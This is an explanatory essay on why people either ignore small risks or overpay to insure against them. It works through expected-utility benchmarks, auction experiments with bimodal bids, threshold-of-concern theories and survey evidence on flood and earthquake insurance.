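# Insurance against unlikely disasters: why people ignore small risks or overpay to cover them

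## What it is worth paying to insure an unlikely loss

When a large loss is unlikely, many people will pay nothing to insure against it, while many others will pay several times its expected cost.

Economists and psychologists have recorded both responses for decades, often for floods, earthquakes and similar disasters, where a modest yearly payment could save a household from ruin. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, report the common observation that people go without such cover even when insurers offer it on favourable terms. Schwarcz (2010), in *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets*, describes demand for catastrophe insurance as generally bimodal, with consumers showing either surprisingly little interest or great enthusiasm.

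Judging whether people pay too little or too much for insurance requires a standard, and the usual one is expected-utility theory. It ranks choices by the average satisfaction (utility) they bring, weighting each outcome by its probability. According to Schwarcz, economists assumed for almost half a century that this theory fully explained why people buy insurance. It has described people's behavior poorly, but it still gives a precise answer to how much they ought to pay.

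### Premiums, loadings and risk aversion

The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $100,000 has an expected loss of $1,000. A fair premium equals the expected loss. An insurer that charged only this would have nothing left for staff, claims handling or profit, so real premiums add a loading to the expected loss. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, write the price of one dollar of cover as p(1 + λ), where p is the probability of the loss and λ is the loading as a fraction of the expected loss. With a 30% loading, cover for the $100,000 loss above costs $1,300.

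Willingness to pay is the highest premium a person would pay for a given cover. In *Valuing Insurance Against Small probability risks*, Mankaï, Marchand and Le (2023) define it as the premium that leaves a person exactly as well off with the insurance as without it.

A risk-averse person prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. In expected-utility theory, this preference comes from diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before. A dollar therefore matters more to someone who has just lost a house than to the same person in an ordinary year, and insurance moves dollars from ordinary years to the disastrous one.

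In *Aspects of Rational Insurance Purchasing*, a reprint of a 1968 article, the economist Jan Mossin (1992) worked out whether such a person, with a given wealth and a given risk, should insure and for how much. Schlesinger (2006), in *Mossin's Theorem for Upper‐Limit Insurance Policies*, summarises the result as full cover at a fair premium and less than full cover once the premium carries a proportional loading.

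Bourlès (2020), in *Economics of insurance*, proves that a risk-averse person offered insurance at a fair premium should cover the whole loss. Someone who has insured only part of it would still be poorer after the loss than in a normal year, so an extra dollar would be worth more to them then. They would therefore pay more than p dollars of premium for another dollar of cover, where p is the probability of the loss. At a fair premium it costs exactly p dollars, so they keep buying until the cover equals the loss. At that point they are equally rich whatever happens, and another dollar of cover is worth only its price. If there is a loading, the dollar of cover costs more than p dollars and they stop earlier. The argument doesn't require p to be large, so it applies to a one-in-a-million loss as well as a one-in-ten loss.

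*Remarks on the Mossin Theorem* extends this result to any class of contracts whose most generous policy covers the whole loss, provided that the rest of the person's wealth is certain. The result can fail when the rest is uncertain too. Flåm (2002), in *Full Coverage for Minor, Recurrent Losses?*, cites Doherty and Schlesinger's 1983 finding that people who also bear a risk no insurer will cover may be right to buy full cover at a loaded premium if the two losses tend to happen together. A homeowner is in roughly this position if a flood that damaged the house would also close their employer.

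### A household with $300,000

Consider a household with $300,000 of wealth and a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in the coming year. Suppose that its utility is the natural logarithm of its wealth, so that every 1% rise in wealth adds the same satisfaction. Without insurance its expected utility is

0.99 × ln(300,000) + 0.01 × ln(200,000) = 12.60748.

A guaranteed wealth of $300,000 × (2/3)^0.01, or about $298,786, has the same utility. The household should therefore be indifferent between carrying the risk and paying $300,000 − $298,786 = $1,214 to remove it. The expected loss is $1,000 of this, and the other $214 is what Bourlès calls the risk premium, the extra amount the household would pay for certainty. If the loading is above roughly 21%, the household is right to refuse full cover.

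A household that refuses full cover may still want partial cover. Bourlès derives a condition for the best amount of insurance, which gives the following figures for this household.

| Loading | Premium for full cover | If the choice is full cover or nothing | Best cover if the household can choose any amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | Buy | $100,000 |
| 10% | $1,100 | Buy | about $72,500 |
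| 20% | $1,200 | Buy, narrowly | about $49,600 |
| 30% | $1,300 | Refuse | about $30,200 |
| 50% | $1,500 | Refuse | None |

The household does best with no insurance at all only when the loading reaches about 49%. But if the insurer offers no policy with less cover, someone who turns down a policy with a 30% loading may be doing what the theory recommends.

Making the loss rarer barely changes how much the household should pay relative to the expected loss. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $10 and the household should pay up to $12.16, which is 1.22 times the expected loss, compared with 1.21 times at 1%. So under the benchmark, willingness to pay at small probabilities never drops to zero or climbs to five or ten times the expected loss.

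Wealth makes more of a difference. With $1 million, the household should pay at most $1,053 for the same cover. With $110,000, it would lose almost everything without cover, and its limit rises to about $2,606. A high bid can be sensible when the loss would nearly ruin the household. It can also reflect stronger risk aversion, which economists often measure by relative risk aversion. Logarithmic utility has a value of 1. At a value of 3, the original household's limit rises from $1,214 to about $1,858.

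How much it is worth paying for insurance depends on the buyer's wealth. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954), a translation of a 1738 paper, introduced logarithmic utility and applied it to a merchant, Caius, who is shipping goods worth 10,000 rubles from Amsterdam to Petersburg. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route at that time of year, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but no insurer will cover the cargo for less than 800, which Caius thinks is outrageous. Bernoulli calculated that Caius should pay if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles and decline if it is above. At a premium of 600 rubles, the threshold rises to 20,478. Two merchants with the same cargo and the same estimate of the risk can therefore be right to make opposite choices.

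The theory justifies paying much less above the expected loss when the possible loss is small. If the same household has a 1% chance of losing $40, the expected loss is 40 cents and risk aversion adds less than a hundredth of a cent. Yet people pay large loadings on small losses. Schwarcz describes a study in which 57% of households offered insurance against telephone-line repairs bought it, paying 45 cents a month for an expected benefit of 26 cents, a loading of about 73%. Flåm reproduces a bound, due to the economist Jacques Drèze, that shows how hard such purchases are to defend. A person who picks a deductible (the first part of a loss, which the policyholder bears) of D dollars must have relative risk aversion of at least λ/(1 + λ) × Y/D, where λ is the loading and Y is the wealth left after the premium and the deductible. For someone with about $300,000 left who picks a $500 deductible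 at a 50% loading, relative risk aversion must be at least 200. People evidently overpay to insure small losses as well as rare disasters, so small probabilities alone cannot explain all of the overpayment.

### Belief and weight

These calculations assume that the household accepts the probability used, but its belief may differ from the insurer's estimate. This difference alone can lead a household to ignore a risk or overpay to cover it. If it believes that the chance of losing the $100,000 is 0.1%, it should pay no more than $122 and will consider a $1,000 premium far too high. If it believes that the chance is 5%, it should pay up to $6,021, about six times the insurer's estimate of the expected loss. Both decisions are consistent with the theory, but at least one of the beliefs must be wrong.

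People can also depart from the benchmark by accepting that the probability is 1% but choosing as if it were something else. A stated probability's influence on a choice is its decision weight, which in expected-utility theory equals the probability itself. Mankaï and colleagues present a decomposition, proposed by Baillon and co-authors in 2022, that separates people's beliefs about a probability from the weight they give it. It divides the gap between willingness to pay and the fair premium into parts due to subjective beliefs, the curvature of utility and probability weighting, plus a residue that the model does not explain. The amount of a bid is not enough to identify its cause, since a bid of zero could come from any of these except ordinary risk aversion, which can only raise the bid.

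Summaries of the field easily lose the distinction between what people believe about a risk and what they will pay to insure against it. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026) reports that individuals often misjudge the likelihood of rare events, either overestimating their frequency or dismissing them. These errors of belief would divide people in their willingness to pay only if people act on their beliefs when they buy insurance. People whose beliefs are all correct could also be divided in what they will pay.

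### Three claims about a split

Talk of a split or of "bimodal" demand can refer to any of three claims, which need different evidence.

In its strictest form, the claim is that different people respond in opposite ways to the same risk. Testing it requires knowing what each person would pay for the same cover, with the probability and size of the loss fixed and known to everyone. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) collected such bids in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* and found that they formed two peaks at a probability of 1%. An average can't test the claim because it doesn't show how people differ. Across 38 studies of insurance against unlikely material losses, Mankaï and colleagues found that people said they would pay, on average, 87% of the expected loss. That average could mean that everyone offered 87 cents per dollar of expected loss, or that half offered nothing and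 half offered $1.74.

Sales records have a related weakness, because any price divides people into buyers and non-buyers. At a premium of $1,250, the household with logarithmic utility refuses full cover, while a slightly more risk-averse neighbour accepts it. The amounts they are willing to pay may differ by less than $100, but the insurer's records show only that one bought and the other did not. To find two peaks in willingness to pay, a researcher has to measure it, or at least observe how purchases change over a wide range of prices.

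To show that the same people ignore one kind of risk, such as floods, and overpay to cover another, such as terrorism, a researcher needs to know how each person values both risks, how likely and how large each loss is, and what each person believes about those losses. Much of the evidence comes from separate groups. Schwarcz compares homeowners in earthquake-prone parts of California, who had made hardly any effort to learn about insurance, with consumers who are keen on cover against terrorism or cancer. These may well be different people. Experiments on wording come closer, since they can vary the description of a risk while keeping the buyers roughly the same. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions*, Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) led consumers to make hypothetical purchases that violate basic laws of probability. If the groups in such an experiment are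 comparable, a difference between them is good evidence that the description of a risk changes what people will pay on average, but it does not establish that anyone neglects one risk while overpaying for another.

The remaining claim is that people ignore a risk for years, rush to insure after a disaster, and perhaps let the policy lapse later. Kunreuther and Pauly argue that a disaster makes the potential loss more concrete, so people start to treat it as probable and consider insurance. Testing this requires following the same households before and after the event and recording their beliefs as well as their purchases, because a flood can be a good reason to revise one's estimate of the chance of flooding. Total sales are a poor substitute, as an example from Kunreuther and Pauly's draft illustrates. In the 1930s, few people at first bought a policy that extended fire insurance to storms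 and other perils. After the 1938 hurricane in the northeastern United States, many individuals wanted it, but many banks also began to require it for a mortgage. A jump in sales that year would have included both homeowners who had changed their minds and homeowners whose lenders required the policy.

Writers often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Schwarcz calls demand bimodal, citing low interest in earthquake cover, gaps in flood insurance, enthusiasm for terrorism policies and buying after disasters, but these examples mix different risks, people and times. McClelland and colleagues describe the bids in their experiment as consistent with field evidence that people either dismiss unlikely hazards or worry too much about them. That is fair, but field evidence from several hazards could look the same if everyone dismissed floods and feared toxic waste, with no differences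 between people. In the laboratory, the two peaks in the bids persisted over 50 rounds, but this could happen even if individuals moved from one peak to the other. Only the sequence of each person's bids can distinguish lasting differences between people from individuals changing their minds.

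## Experiments in which people bid nothing or far more than the expected loss

In the experiments that McClelland and colleagues published in 1993, students bid real money for insurance against a loss whose probability they could see. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987), a draft report for the US Environmental Protection Agency on public fear of hazardous waste, describes experiments of the same design in more detail. The details of the method and results given here come from that draft, which the agency had not reviewed, so some figures may differ from the published ones.

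### How the auction worked

Eight economics undergraduates at the University of Colorado took part in each session. An experimenter showed them 100 red and white poker chips, put the chips in a bag and drew one. The number of red chips set the probability of a loss, so one red chip meant a 1% chance. If the chip drawn was white, everyone received $1, and if it was red, everyone without insurance lost $4. The students started with $10, or $65 in the sessions with the highest probabilities, and kept whatever they had at the end.

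Before each draw, participants typed in their bids for insurance. The four highest bidders each received one of the four policies and paid the fifth-highest bid. This is a form of Vickrey auction, in which a winner's own bid does not set the price.

The rule is meant to make people bid what the insurance is worth to them. Suppose a policy is worth 10 cents to a student. Bidding 15 cents instead changes the result only when the price is between 10 and 15 cents, and then she overpays. Bidding 5 cents changes it only when the price is between 5 and 10 cents, and then she misses a policy worth more to her than its price. Kagel therefore calls bidding one's true valuation a dominant strategy in a Vickrey auction, meaning it is the best choice whatever other people bid.

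The experimenters drew the colours in a fixed sequence, telling them apart by touch, so that students in every session had the same experience. The students never questioned the draws, but they suspected that the computer's auction was rigged, which gave those who believed it less reason to bid truthfully.

### Bids to avoid a $4 loss

Forty students bid for ten rounds at each of four probabilities (1%, 10%, 20% and 40%), and another 24 bid at 60% and 90%. At 20% and above, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 10%, it was somewhat higher. At 1%, the average bid was about 10 cents, or 2.5 times the expected loss of 4 cents.

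When the chance of loss was 1%, few students bid close to the average. About 26% of the bids were zero, and the rest averaged 3.4 times the expected loss. The highest bids were around 50 times the expected loss, or $2 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $4. Converting the figures that McClelland and colleagues give for each round into numbers of students and cents shows that the split between zero and positive bids also changed from round to round.

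| Round at 1% | Students bidding zero, out of 40 | Average of the other bids |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 cents |
| 2 | 15 | 9 cents |
| 3 | 13 | 14 cents |
| 4 | 10 | 12 cents |
| 5 | 9 | 14 cents |
| 6 | 9 | 16 cents |
| 7 | 11 | 13 cents |
| 8 | 6 | 13 cents |
| 9 | 7 | 13 cents |
| 10 | 8 | 20 cents |

Ordinary risk aversion cannot explain the high bids. McClelland and colleagues calculated that someone with $100,000 would need relative risk aversion of about 33,000 to pay 2.5 times the expected loss here, whereas the largest estimate they knew of from real markets was about 2.

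McClelland and colleagues' own explanation has two parts. People face too many small risks to think about them all, so they first decide whether a risk deserves any attention, and bid zero if it doesn't. Everyone else starts from the full loss and adjusts downwards for the probability, but stops too soon. The researchers estimated that the average student who bid anything stopped 2.3% short of the full adjustment. At a probability of 20%, the full adjustment is from $4 to 80 cents, and stopping 2.3% short adds about 7 cents, which hardly matters. At 1%, the full adjustment is from $4 to 4 cents, and the same percentage error adds about 9 cents, which more than triples the bid.

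This explains how a small mistake could lead people to pay several times the expected loss. The evidence that the students actually reasoned this way is weaker. In interviews afterwards, none of them reported calculating the expected loss. But the estimate of 2.3% comes from a line fitted to six averages, one for each probability, and many other accounts of overpayment would fit them about as well.

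### Bids to avoid a $40 loss

Perhaps the students ignored the 1% risk because they had only $4 to lose. To find out, McClelland and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 48 students faced a 1% chance of losing $40 in each of 50 rounds, without any practice. The expected loss was 40 cents. The most common bid was $1, and the next most common was zero. Relative to the expected loss, the bids were distributed much as before, so the larger stake did not eliminate the zero bids.

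It also gave a second argument against risk aversion as the explanation. If risk aversion made students pay 2.5 times the expected loss to avoid losing $4, they should have paid a far higher multiple to avoid losing $40, but they did not.

The experimenters drew white chips for 32 rounds and a red one in round 33. To follow the split, McClelland and colleagues put bids above roughly half the expected loss in an upper group. They estimated that this group held about 88% of the bids at the start and 80% just before the red chip. In the next round its share fell to about 67%, even though the red chip had been returned to the bag and the odds were the same. McClelland and colleagues attribute the fall to the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that an event is less likely just after it has happened. Within the upper group, the average bid fell from about 5.3 times the expected loss to 2.5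 times before the red chip, then rose to about 4.2 times by the end.

The effect of experience is hard to interpret. With $4 at stake, students bid zero less often after a run of white chips, and McClelland and colleagues attribute this to a feeling that a red chip was due. With $40 at stake, low bids were more common after a run of white chips, and they suggest that students had grown used to nothing happening. The two groups did have different histories, since the $4 group had already suffered losses at higher probabilities. But an explanation in which white chips can either raise or lower bids needs a further experiment to test it.

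McClelland and colleagues also compared the bids with a survey of people living near a landfill in California. Some residents rated the landfill's health risk about as low as that of consuming saccharin, while others rated it near that of smoking a pack of cigarettes a day. The bids and the ratings both had two peaks, but the residents disagreed about how large the risk was. The students had all seen the same chips go into the bag, so most of their disagreement must have been about how much it was worth paying to avoid a 1% risk.

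### Are there two kinds of people?

The auction did not accept bids below zero, which could create a peak at zero even if there were only one kind of person. The peak is therefore not enough to conclude that some people ignore small risks and others exaggerate them.

Suppose that everyone's judgment of the insurance is noisy, and the bids they would like to make in the $4 experiment follow a single bell curve with a mean of 8 cents and a standard deviation of 12.5 cents. The auction would record any negative bids as zeros. About 26% of the recorded bids would then be zero, and the average would be 10 cents, 2.5 times the expected loss. The experiment produced almost exactly these figures. McClelland and colleagues recognised that people who adjusted too far downwards could end up bidding zero, but they assumed that this was rare and counted every zero as a decision to ignore the risk.

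The second peak is also less certain than it looks in their charts, which group the bids into ranges that double in width. With $40 at stake, the range containing the $1 peak runs from about 63 cents to $1.25, four times as wide as the range containing 25 cents. If bids were spread evenly between zero and $1.25, half of them would fall in the widest range and the chart would show a peak there. Students also strongly preferred round sums, which is another possible cause of the peak at exactly $1. Each of them received a dollar after a white chip, so some may have been spending that round's income. But that can't explain the high bids in the $4 experiment, which were mostly far below a dollar.

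The pattern of bids in the $40 experiment does favour the idea of two groups. There were fewer bids around 10 cents than at zero, and fewer still around 25 cents, before the number rose towards $1. If the bids had formed a single bell curve centred well above zero, the number would have risen throughout that range. The dip suggests a real cluster of people who thought the insurance was worth little or nothing. But the chart pools 50 bids from each of only 48 students, so a handful who repeatedly bid 10 cents could have produced much of the pattern.

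Students might also bid zero for several reasons, including to protest against the auction. Those who objected to it would probably have bid zero at every probability, but the curve that McClelland and colleagues fitted puts zeros at only about 7% when the chance of loss was 20%. The same 40 students bid at both probabilities, so protest can explain only a small part of the 26%.

Rounding is a more serious possibility. With $4 at stake, a student who thought the insurance was worth 2 cents had no round sum between zero and 5 cents to bid. With $40 at stake, students could choose low round sums such as 10 or 25 cents, and some did. McClelland and colleagues take this as a sign that people who seem to ignore a risk may start from zero and adjust upwards a little. If so, some of the zero bids in the first experiment came from people who gave the risk a little weight.

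The auction also gave students little reason to choose carefully among low bids. With $40 at stake, the price stayed near $1 for much of the experiment. Someone who valued the insurance at 30 cents would almost never win, so she lost nothing by bidding zero. This could have led more students to bid zero in later rounds, but it does not explain why 16 of the 40 students in the $4 experiment bid zero in their first round at 1%, before they had seen a price at that probability.

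McClelland and colleagues identified the two peaks by looking at charts, and they report no formal test for them in their draft. A spike at zero would not be enough to show two groups, because a single distribution cut off at zero could also produce one. A useful test would compare that single distribution with a mixture of two groups, while accounting for each student's repeated bids.

Many students switched between bidding zero and bidding a positive amount. With $4 at stake, the number bidding zero fell from 16 in the first round to 6 in the eighth, so at least 10 of the original 16 switched to a positive bid. At least two students switched to zero between rounds 6 and 7, when the number of zeros rose from 9 to 11. Behaviour may have been steadier in some longer runs of the $40 game. McClelland and colleagues say that over more than 100 rounds most people either bought insurance for about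 $1 each time or bid zero, and that those who usually bought it often went broke. However, they report mainly totals and averages, not each person's sequence of bids.

### Real and hypothetical money

Much research on insurance asks people what they would pay without making them pay it. Before the auctions for the $4 insurance, McClelland and colleagues asked the students for hypothetical bids. These averaged about twice the real bids at probabilities of 1% and 10%, but were lower than the real bids at high probabilities. The students gave more hypothetical bids after taking part in auctions at other probabilities. Those predicted the real bids well at 20% and above, but were still about twice as high at 1% and 10%.

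Lack of practice may explain part of this gap. At 1%, hypothetical bids were about twice the real ones, which were 2.5 times the expected loss. McClelland and colleagues therefore guessed that complete beginners would bid about five times the expected loss even with real money. The opening bids in the $40 experiment were about that high. *Hypothetical and Real Consequences in Experimental Auctions for Insurance against Low Probability* (McClelland, Schulze and Irwin, 1992) returned to the comparison. A comparison of averages cannot show whether real money changes the share of people who would pay nothing, which is the important question for the two peaks.

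### Later experiments and the role of worry

Not every experiment of this period found overpayment at low probabilities. In *Experimental markets for insurance*, Camerer and Kunreuther (1989) found that prices came close to the expected loss in a market where both buyers and sellers made offers. McClelland and colleagues attributed the difference to the participants, who came from decision science and finance classes at the Wharton School and already knew about expected value. That may be right, but the Colorado students were studying economics, so the two groups were fairly similar. The market itself may also matter, because a price near the expected loss can emerge even if some buyers would pay nothing and others far more.

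Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, used large sums of real money and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, had described the same split as replicating the puzzle from earlier research. The 2002 paper appears to be an earlier version of the same study, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. The experiment supports the general finding but does not directly repeat the 1993 procedure, because it used higher stakes and a different range of probabilities. The statistical problem also remains, because a single spread of values cut off at zero would produce both many zeros and some very high bids.

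Schade and colleagues gave some participants exact probabilities and others ambiguous ones, where they did not know the probability. Ambiguity reduced the share of people who would pay nothing and raised the amounts that the others would pay. Camerer and Kunreuther found no such effect in their market, and Di Mauro and Maffioletti (2001), in *The Valuation of Insurance under Uncertainty*, found only a weak one in an auction with real incentives. Most real disasters have ambiguous probabilities, so bids based on counted chips may overstate how many people would pay nothing to insure against them.

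Among people facing ambiguous probabilities, worry influenced what they would pay much more than their own estimate of the probability did. Schade and colleagues compared the two using elasticities, the percentage change in willingness to pay associated with a 1% change in each factor. The 2002 analysis also found that people's concern predicted whether they would pay nothing or far too much, while their judgments of the probability did not.

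When Schade and colleagues made an ambiguous loss 1,000 times more likely, willingness to pay hardly changed. Under expected-utility theory, it should have risen roughly 1,000-fold. People may have found both probabilities too small to tell apart, or they may have reacted to the loss with little regard to its probability. The link between worry and high bids fits the second explanation, but it does not prove that worry caused the bids, because someone who cares more about losing the money will probably both worry more and pay more.

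## The view that small probabilities are treated as zero

People who pay nothing for insurance may be ignoring any loss that seems less likely than their threshold of concern, a probability written p*, however large the loss is. The economist Howard Kunreuther, who stated the idea in this form in 1996, supposed that people set their thresholds unconsciously.

When the probability of a loss is below a household's threshold, neither the premium nor the size of the loss affects its decision to insure. Under the expected-utility benchmark, the household with $300,000 should pay up to $1,214 to cover a 1% chance of losing $100,000, and up to about $5,327 if it could lose $250,000. But if its threshold is 2%, it will pay nothing in either case and will turn down a policy even at half the fair premium.

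A household may ignore a risk because it underestimates the probability or because its threshold is high. One household may accept that the chance of a loss is 1% but ignore it because its threshold is 2%. Another may have a threshold of 0.5% but wrongly believe that the chance is only 0.1%. Telling both households the true probability would change only the second household's decision.

### Why people might use a threshold

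Before McClelland and colleagues, Kunreuther and Slovic (1977) suggested in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and face too many small risks to think about them all. Their argument builds on Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people cope with a complicated world by making decisions with a simplified model of it. Ignoring unlikely losses is an easy way to simplify, since people then don't have to estimate the damage, find out the premium and compare the two.

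The rule would explain several puzzles about insurance. Subsidies would do little to sell flood policies, because even a cheap policy is a waste of money to someone who assumes the flood won't happen. People could rush to insure after a disaster because it pushes the perceived probability above their thresholds. The rule might also explain why drivers neglect seat belts. In *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argue that the risk on any one trip may be too low to concern a driver, although it adds up over a lifetime of driving.

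But the rule can serve people badly. A household that faces 100 independent hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking this year, has about a 1% chance of suffering at least one of them. If its threshold is 1 in 1,000, it will ignore all 100. It will also ignore a ruinous loss as readily as a trivial one. People with limited attention have to ignore some risks, but they would do better with a rule that made an exception for enormous losses. Limited attention is therefore a better reason to expect people to filter risks than to expect them to filter by probability alone.

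### Games with urns and farms

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1977) found that people bought more insurance against likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. The figures given here come from a chapter of *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978), where the researchers described their experiments again.

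In the main game, 109 people imagined drawing one ball from each of six urns. If they drew a blue ball, they would lose points unless they had bought insurance. The urn with the least likely loss held 1 blue ball and 999 red ones, and the loss was 1,000 points. The urn with the most likely loss held 250 blue balls and 750 red ones, and the loss was 4 points. The premium for each urn was one point, equal to the expected loss.

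A risk-averse person should insure against all six losses and would benefit most from covering the rarest. But only about 20% of participants insured against the 1-in-1,000 loss, while more than 80% insured against the 1-in-4 loss. The preference for insuring likely losses persisted when the researchers reversed the order of the urns, raised or lowered the premium, or recruited members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses, who made insurance decisions for their own households.

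The urn game was hypothetical. For a more realistic test, the researchers had 30 people manage an imaginary farm for 15 rounds on a computer, choosing crops, fertiliser and insurance. Each farm began with a net worth of about $200,000. For $500 each, players could insure against five hazards, which ranged from a 1-in-4 chance of losing $1,980 to a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to bankrupt the farm. In a second version, 31 people earned between $2.50 and $20 depending on how well their farms did.

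| Game | Insured only against the likeliest losses | Insured only against the rarest losses | Insured against everything | Bought no insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six urns | 46.0% | 6.7% | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| Eight urns | 48.4% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Farm, hourly pay | 27.3% | 11.8% | 30.0% | 8.0% |
| Farm, pay based on results | 24.7% | 17.2% | 33.3% | 9.4% |

The remaining choices followed other patterns, such as insuring only against losses of middling probability.

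People who like insurance but treat probabilities below some threshold as zero should insure against all losses more likely than that threshold, and no others. In the six-urn game, 46% did this. Those who insured against everything or nothing could also have had thresholds, either very low or very high, but their choices fit many other explanations.

The pattern was weaker in the farm game. In the hourly-pay version, the number of people who insured against all five hazards rose from 5 in the first round to 15 in the last. The researchers suggest that players may have become more attentive to insurance, or had more to protect as their farms grew. They may also have thought that the rare disasters were due. If people do have thresholds, a few hours of practice may lower them.

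### Other explanations for the games

Slovic and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, that each additional point lost may hurt less than the one before. A loss of 1,000 points would then feel less than 1,000 times as bad as a loss of one. Economists call a utility function with this shape convex over losses. It makes people willing to risk a large loss to avoid a small certain one, even if they don't ignore small probabilities.

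Convexity explains why the rarest loss was the least popular to insure against, but it fits the other results poorly. Suppose the pain of a loss equals the square root of the points lost. Paying the premium then causes 1 unit of pain. The average pain from going without insurance is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, for the rarest loss and 0.25 × √4, or 0.5, for the most likely one. Such a person should refuse insurance for every urn, yet more than 80% of participants bought it for the most likely loss. In the auctions run by McClelland and colleagues, the same person would bid at most 0.04 cents to avoid a 1% chance of losing $4, about a hundredth of the expected loss. The students who bid anything bid, on average, more than three times the expected loss.

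The threshold rule fits the urn results better, and most participants mentioned something like it when they explained their choices. One said that for the two rarest losses "the chances of picking the blue ball are too small to worry about". But probability can't have been all that mattered. In another game, 57% of participants would insure against a 25% chance of losing 200 points, but only 43% would insure against a 25% chance of losing 5,000 points, with both premiums equal to the expected loss. Each person should have ignored both losses or neither if they were following a rule based only on probability.

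Some participants may have disliked paying for insurance they would probably never use. The researchers offered 35 people a policy covering eight urns for 8 points, and 11 bought it. They then offered the same people a policy that cost 12 points but refunded the premium if no blue ball came up, and 22 bought it. People who want something back for their premium will prefer to insure against likely losses even if they don't treat small probabilities as zero.

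Telling participants to end up with as few negative points as possible may also have contributed. For the rarest loss, going without insurance would achieve this 999 times out of 1,000.

Even within this research, the preference for insuring likely losses did not always appear. In one experiment with dollar amounts instead of points, 63% insured against a 1-in-100 chance of losing $100, and 58% insured against a 1-in-20 chance of losing $20. The groups had only about 18 people each, so this small difference is weak evidence of which loss people preferred to insure, but the results showed no sign of the steep fall seen in the urn game.

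Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, found the opposite of the urn game's result. He gave 118 students in Vienna the same six probabilities, but described them as the average number of losses per thousand and stated the losses in money. At a fair premium, 59.8% would insure against the 1-in-1,000 loss and only 28.2% against the 1-in-4 loss. He concluded that the urn game's design had produced the preference for insuring against likelier losses. Laury and co-authors (2009), using real money, also found more insurance against rarer losses. Because Theil changed both the description of the probabilities and the units of loss, his experiment can't show which change mattered. About 40% of his students still refused fair insurance against the rarest loss, so some of them could still have been ignoring risks below a threshold.

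### Homeowners facing floods and earthquakes

Kunreuther's team also looked for the rule outside the laboratory. In 1974, interviewers questioned 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. The researchers chose the sample so that about half were insured. This let them compare buyers with non-buyers, but the sample can't be used to estimate what share of homeowners in these areas had insurance.

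To help people express very small probabilities, the interviewers showed them a card listing a newborn boy's chances of reaching various ages, from 1 in 2 for age 70 to 1 in 100,000 for age 108. Many uninsured homeowners put the chance of a severe disaster damaging their home in the next year at 1 in 100,000 or less. The uninsured gave much lower probabilities than the insured in flood areas, but the gap was much smaller in earthquake areas.

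This would be expected if people insured only against risks above a threshold, but it is mostly evidence about beliefs. Someone who really thinks the chance of a flood is 1 in 100,000 should pay very little for insurance under the expected-utility benchmark too. Kunreuther and colleagues also point out that some homeowners may have given low probabilities to justify having no insurance, and that insured homeowners may have given high ones to justify buying it.

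The survey therefore led the researchers to a broader account, in which a threshold is only the first step. Homeowners first decide whether the hazard is a problem, then learn that insurance exists, and only then consider whether to buy it. The data support the first step. In a statistical model of the flood sample, homeowners who considered flooding a serious problem were about 36 percentage points more likely to be insured than those who saw no problem. But the gap was almost the same, about 38 points, between homeowners who knew someone with flood insurance and those who didn't. Among the Californians, the corresponding gap for earthquake insurance was about 52 points. Neighbours may share a real risk or buy from the same agent, so these figures don't prove that people copy their friends. Still, a low perceived probability seems to be only one reason for going without insurance.

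Among uninsured homeowners who could say what they would pay for insurance, 34% of those in earthquake areas and 27% of those in flood areas named more than the actual average premium, so they had not dismissed the risk as zero. Few seem to have been counting on the government, since most uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid after a disaster.

The insured homeowners pose a different problem for the threshold view. Kunreuther and colleagues compared the price each homeowner reported with the probability and cost of the damage they expected. Among those who had bought insurance voluntarily and could give the necessary estimates, almost 30% in flood areas and almost 40% in earthquake areas were paying about ten or more times the average payout implied by their own estimates. Some were paying more than 100 times that payout. They may have bought the insurance for smaller, more frequent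 disasters, or found very small probabilities hard to express. But if their answers were accurate, they had insured against losses they considered extremely unlikely, so their thresholds must have been extremely low.

### Measuring the threshold directly

An experiment can look for thresholds by raising the probability of a loss until each person agrees to pay something. Researchers did this online with 1,041 Dutch homeowners. *Flood insurance demand and probability weighting* (Robinson and Botzen, 2020) also used the homeowners' answers to study how people weight probabilities.

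Participants imagined owning a €240,000 house in an area that could flood, with €60,000 in the bank and no prospect of government compensation. They considered nine probabilities of a flood that would cause €60,000 of damage, starting at 1 in 10,000 and rising to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and so on. Each time, they could accept the risk or buy full cover. If they chose cover, they picked the most they would pay from a list of 16 amounts between €1 and €60,000, then gave a more precise figure. For 624 participants, there was a small chance of receiving real money based on one of their answers, at one cent for each euro in the experiment. This incentive made no detectable difference to their thresholds.

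The researchers set aside 59 people who never offered anything, because their answers could not show the probability at which they would start to pay. Of the other 982, 79.7% offered something at the first probability, 1 in 10,000. Most thresholds, if they exist, must therefore lie below the range the experiment tested. Even with the 59 included, only about a quarter of the whole sample offered nothing at 1 in 10,000.

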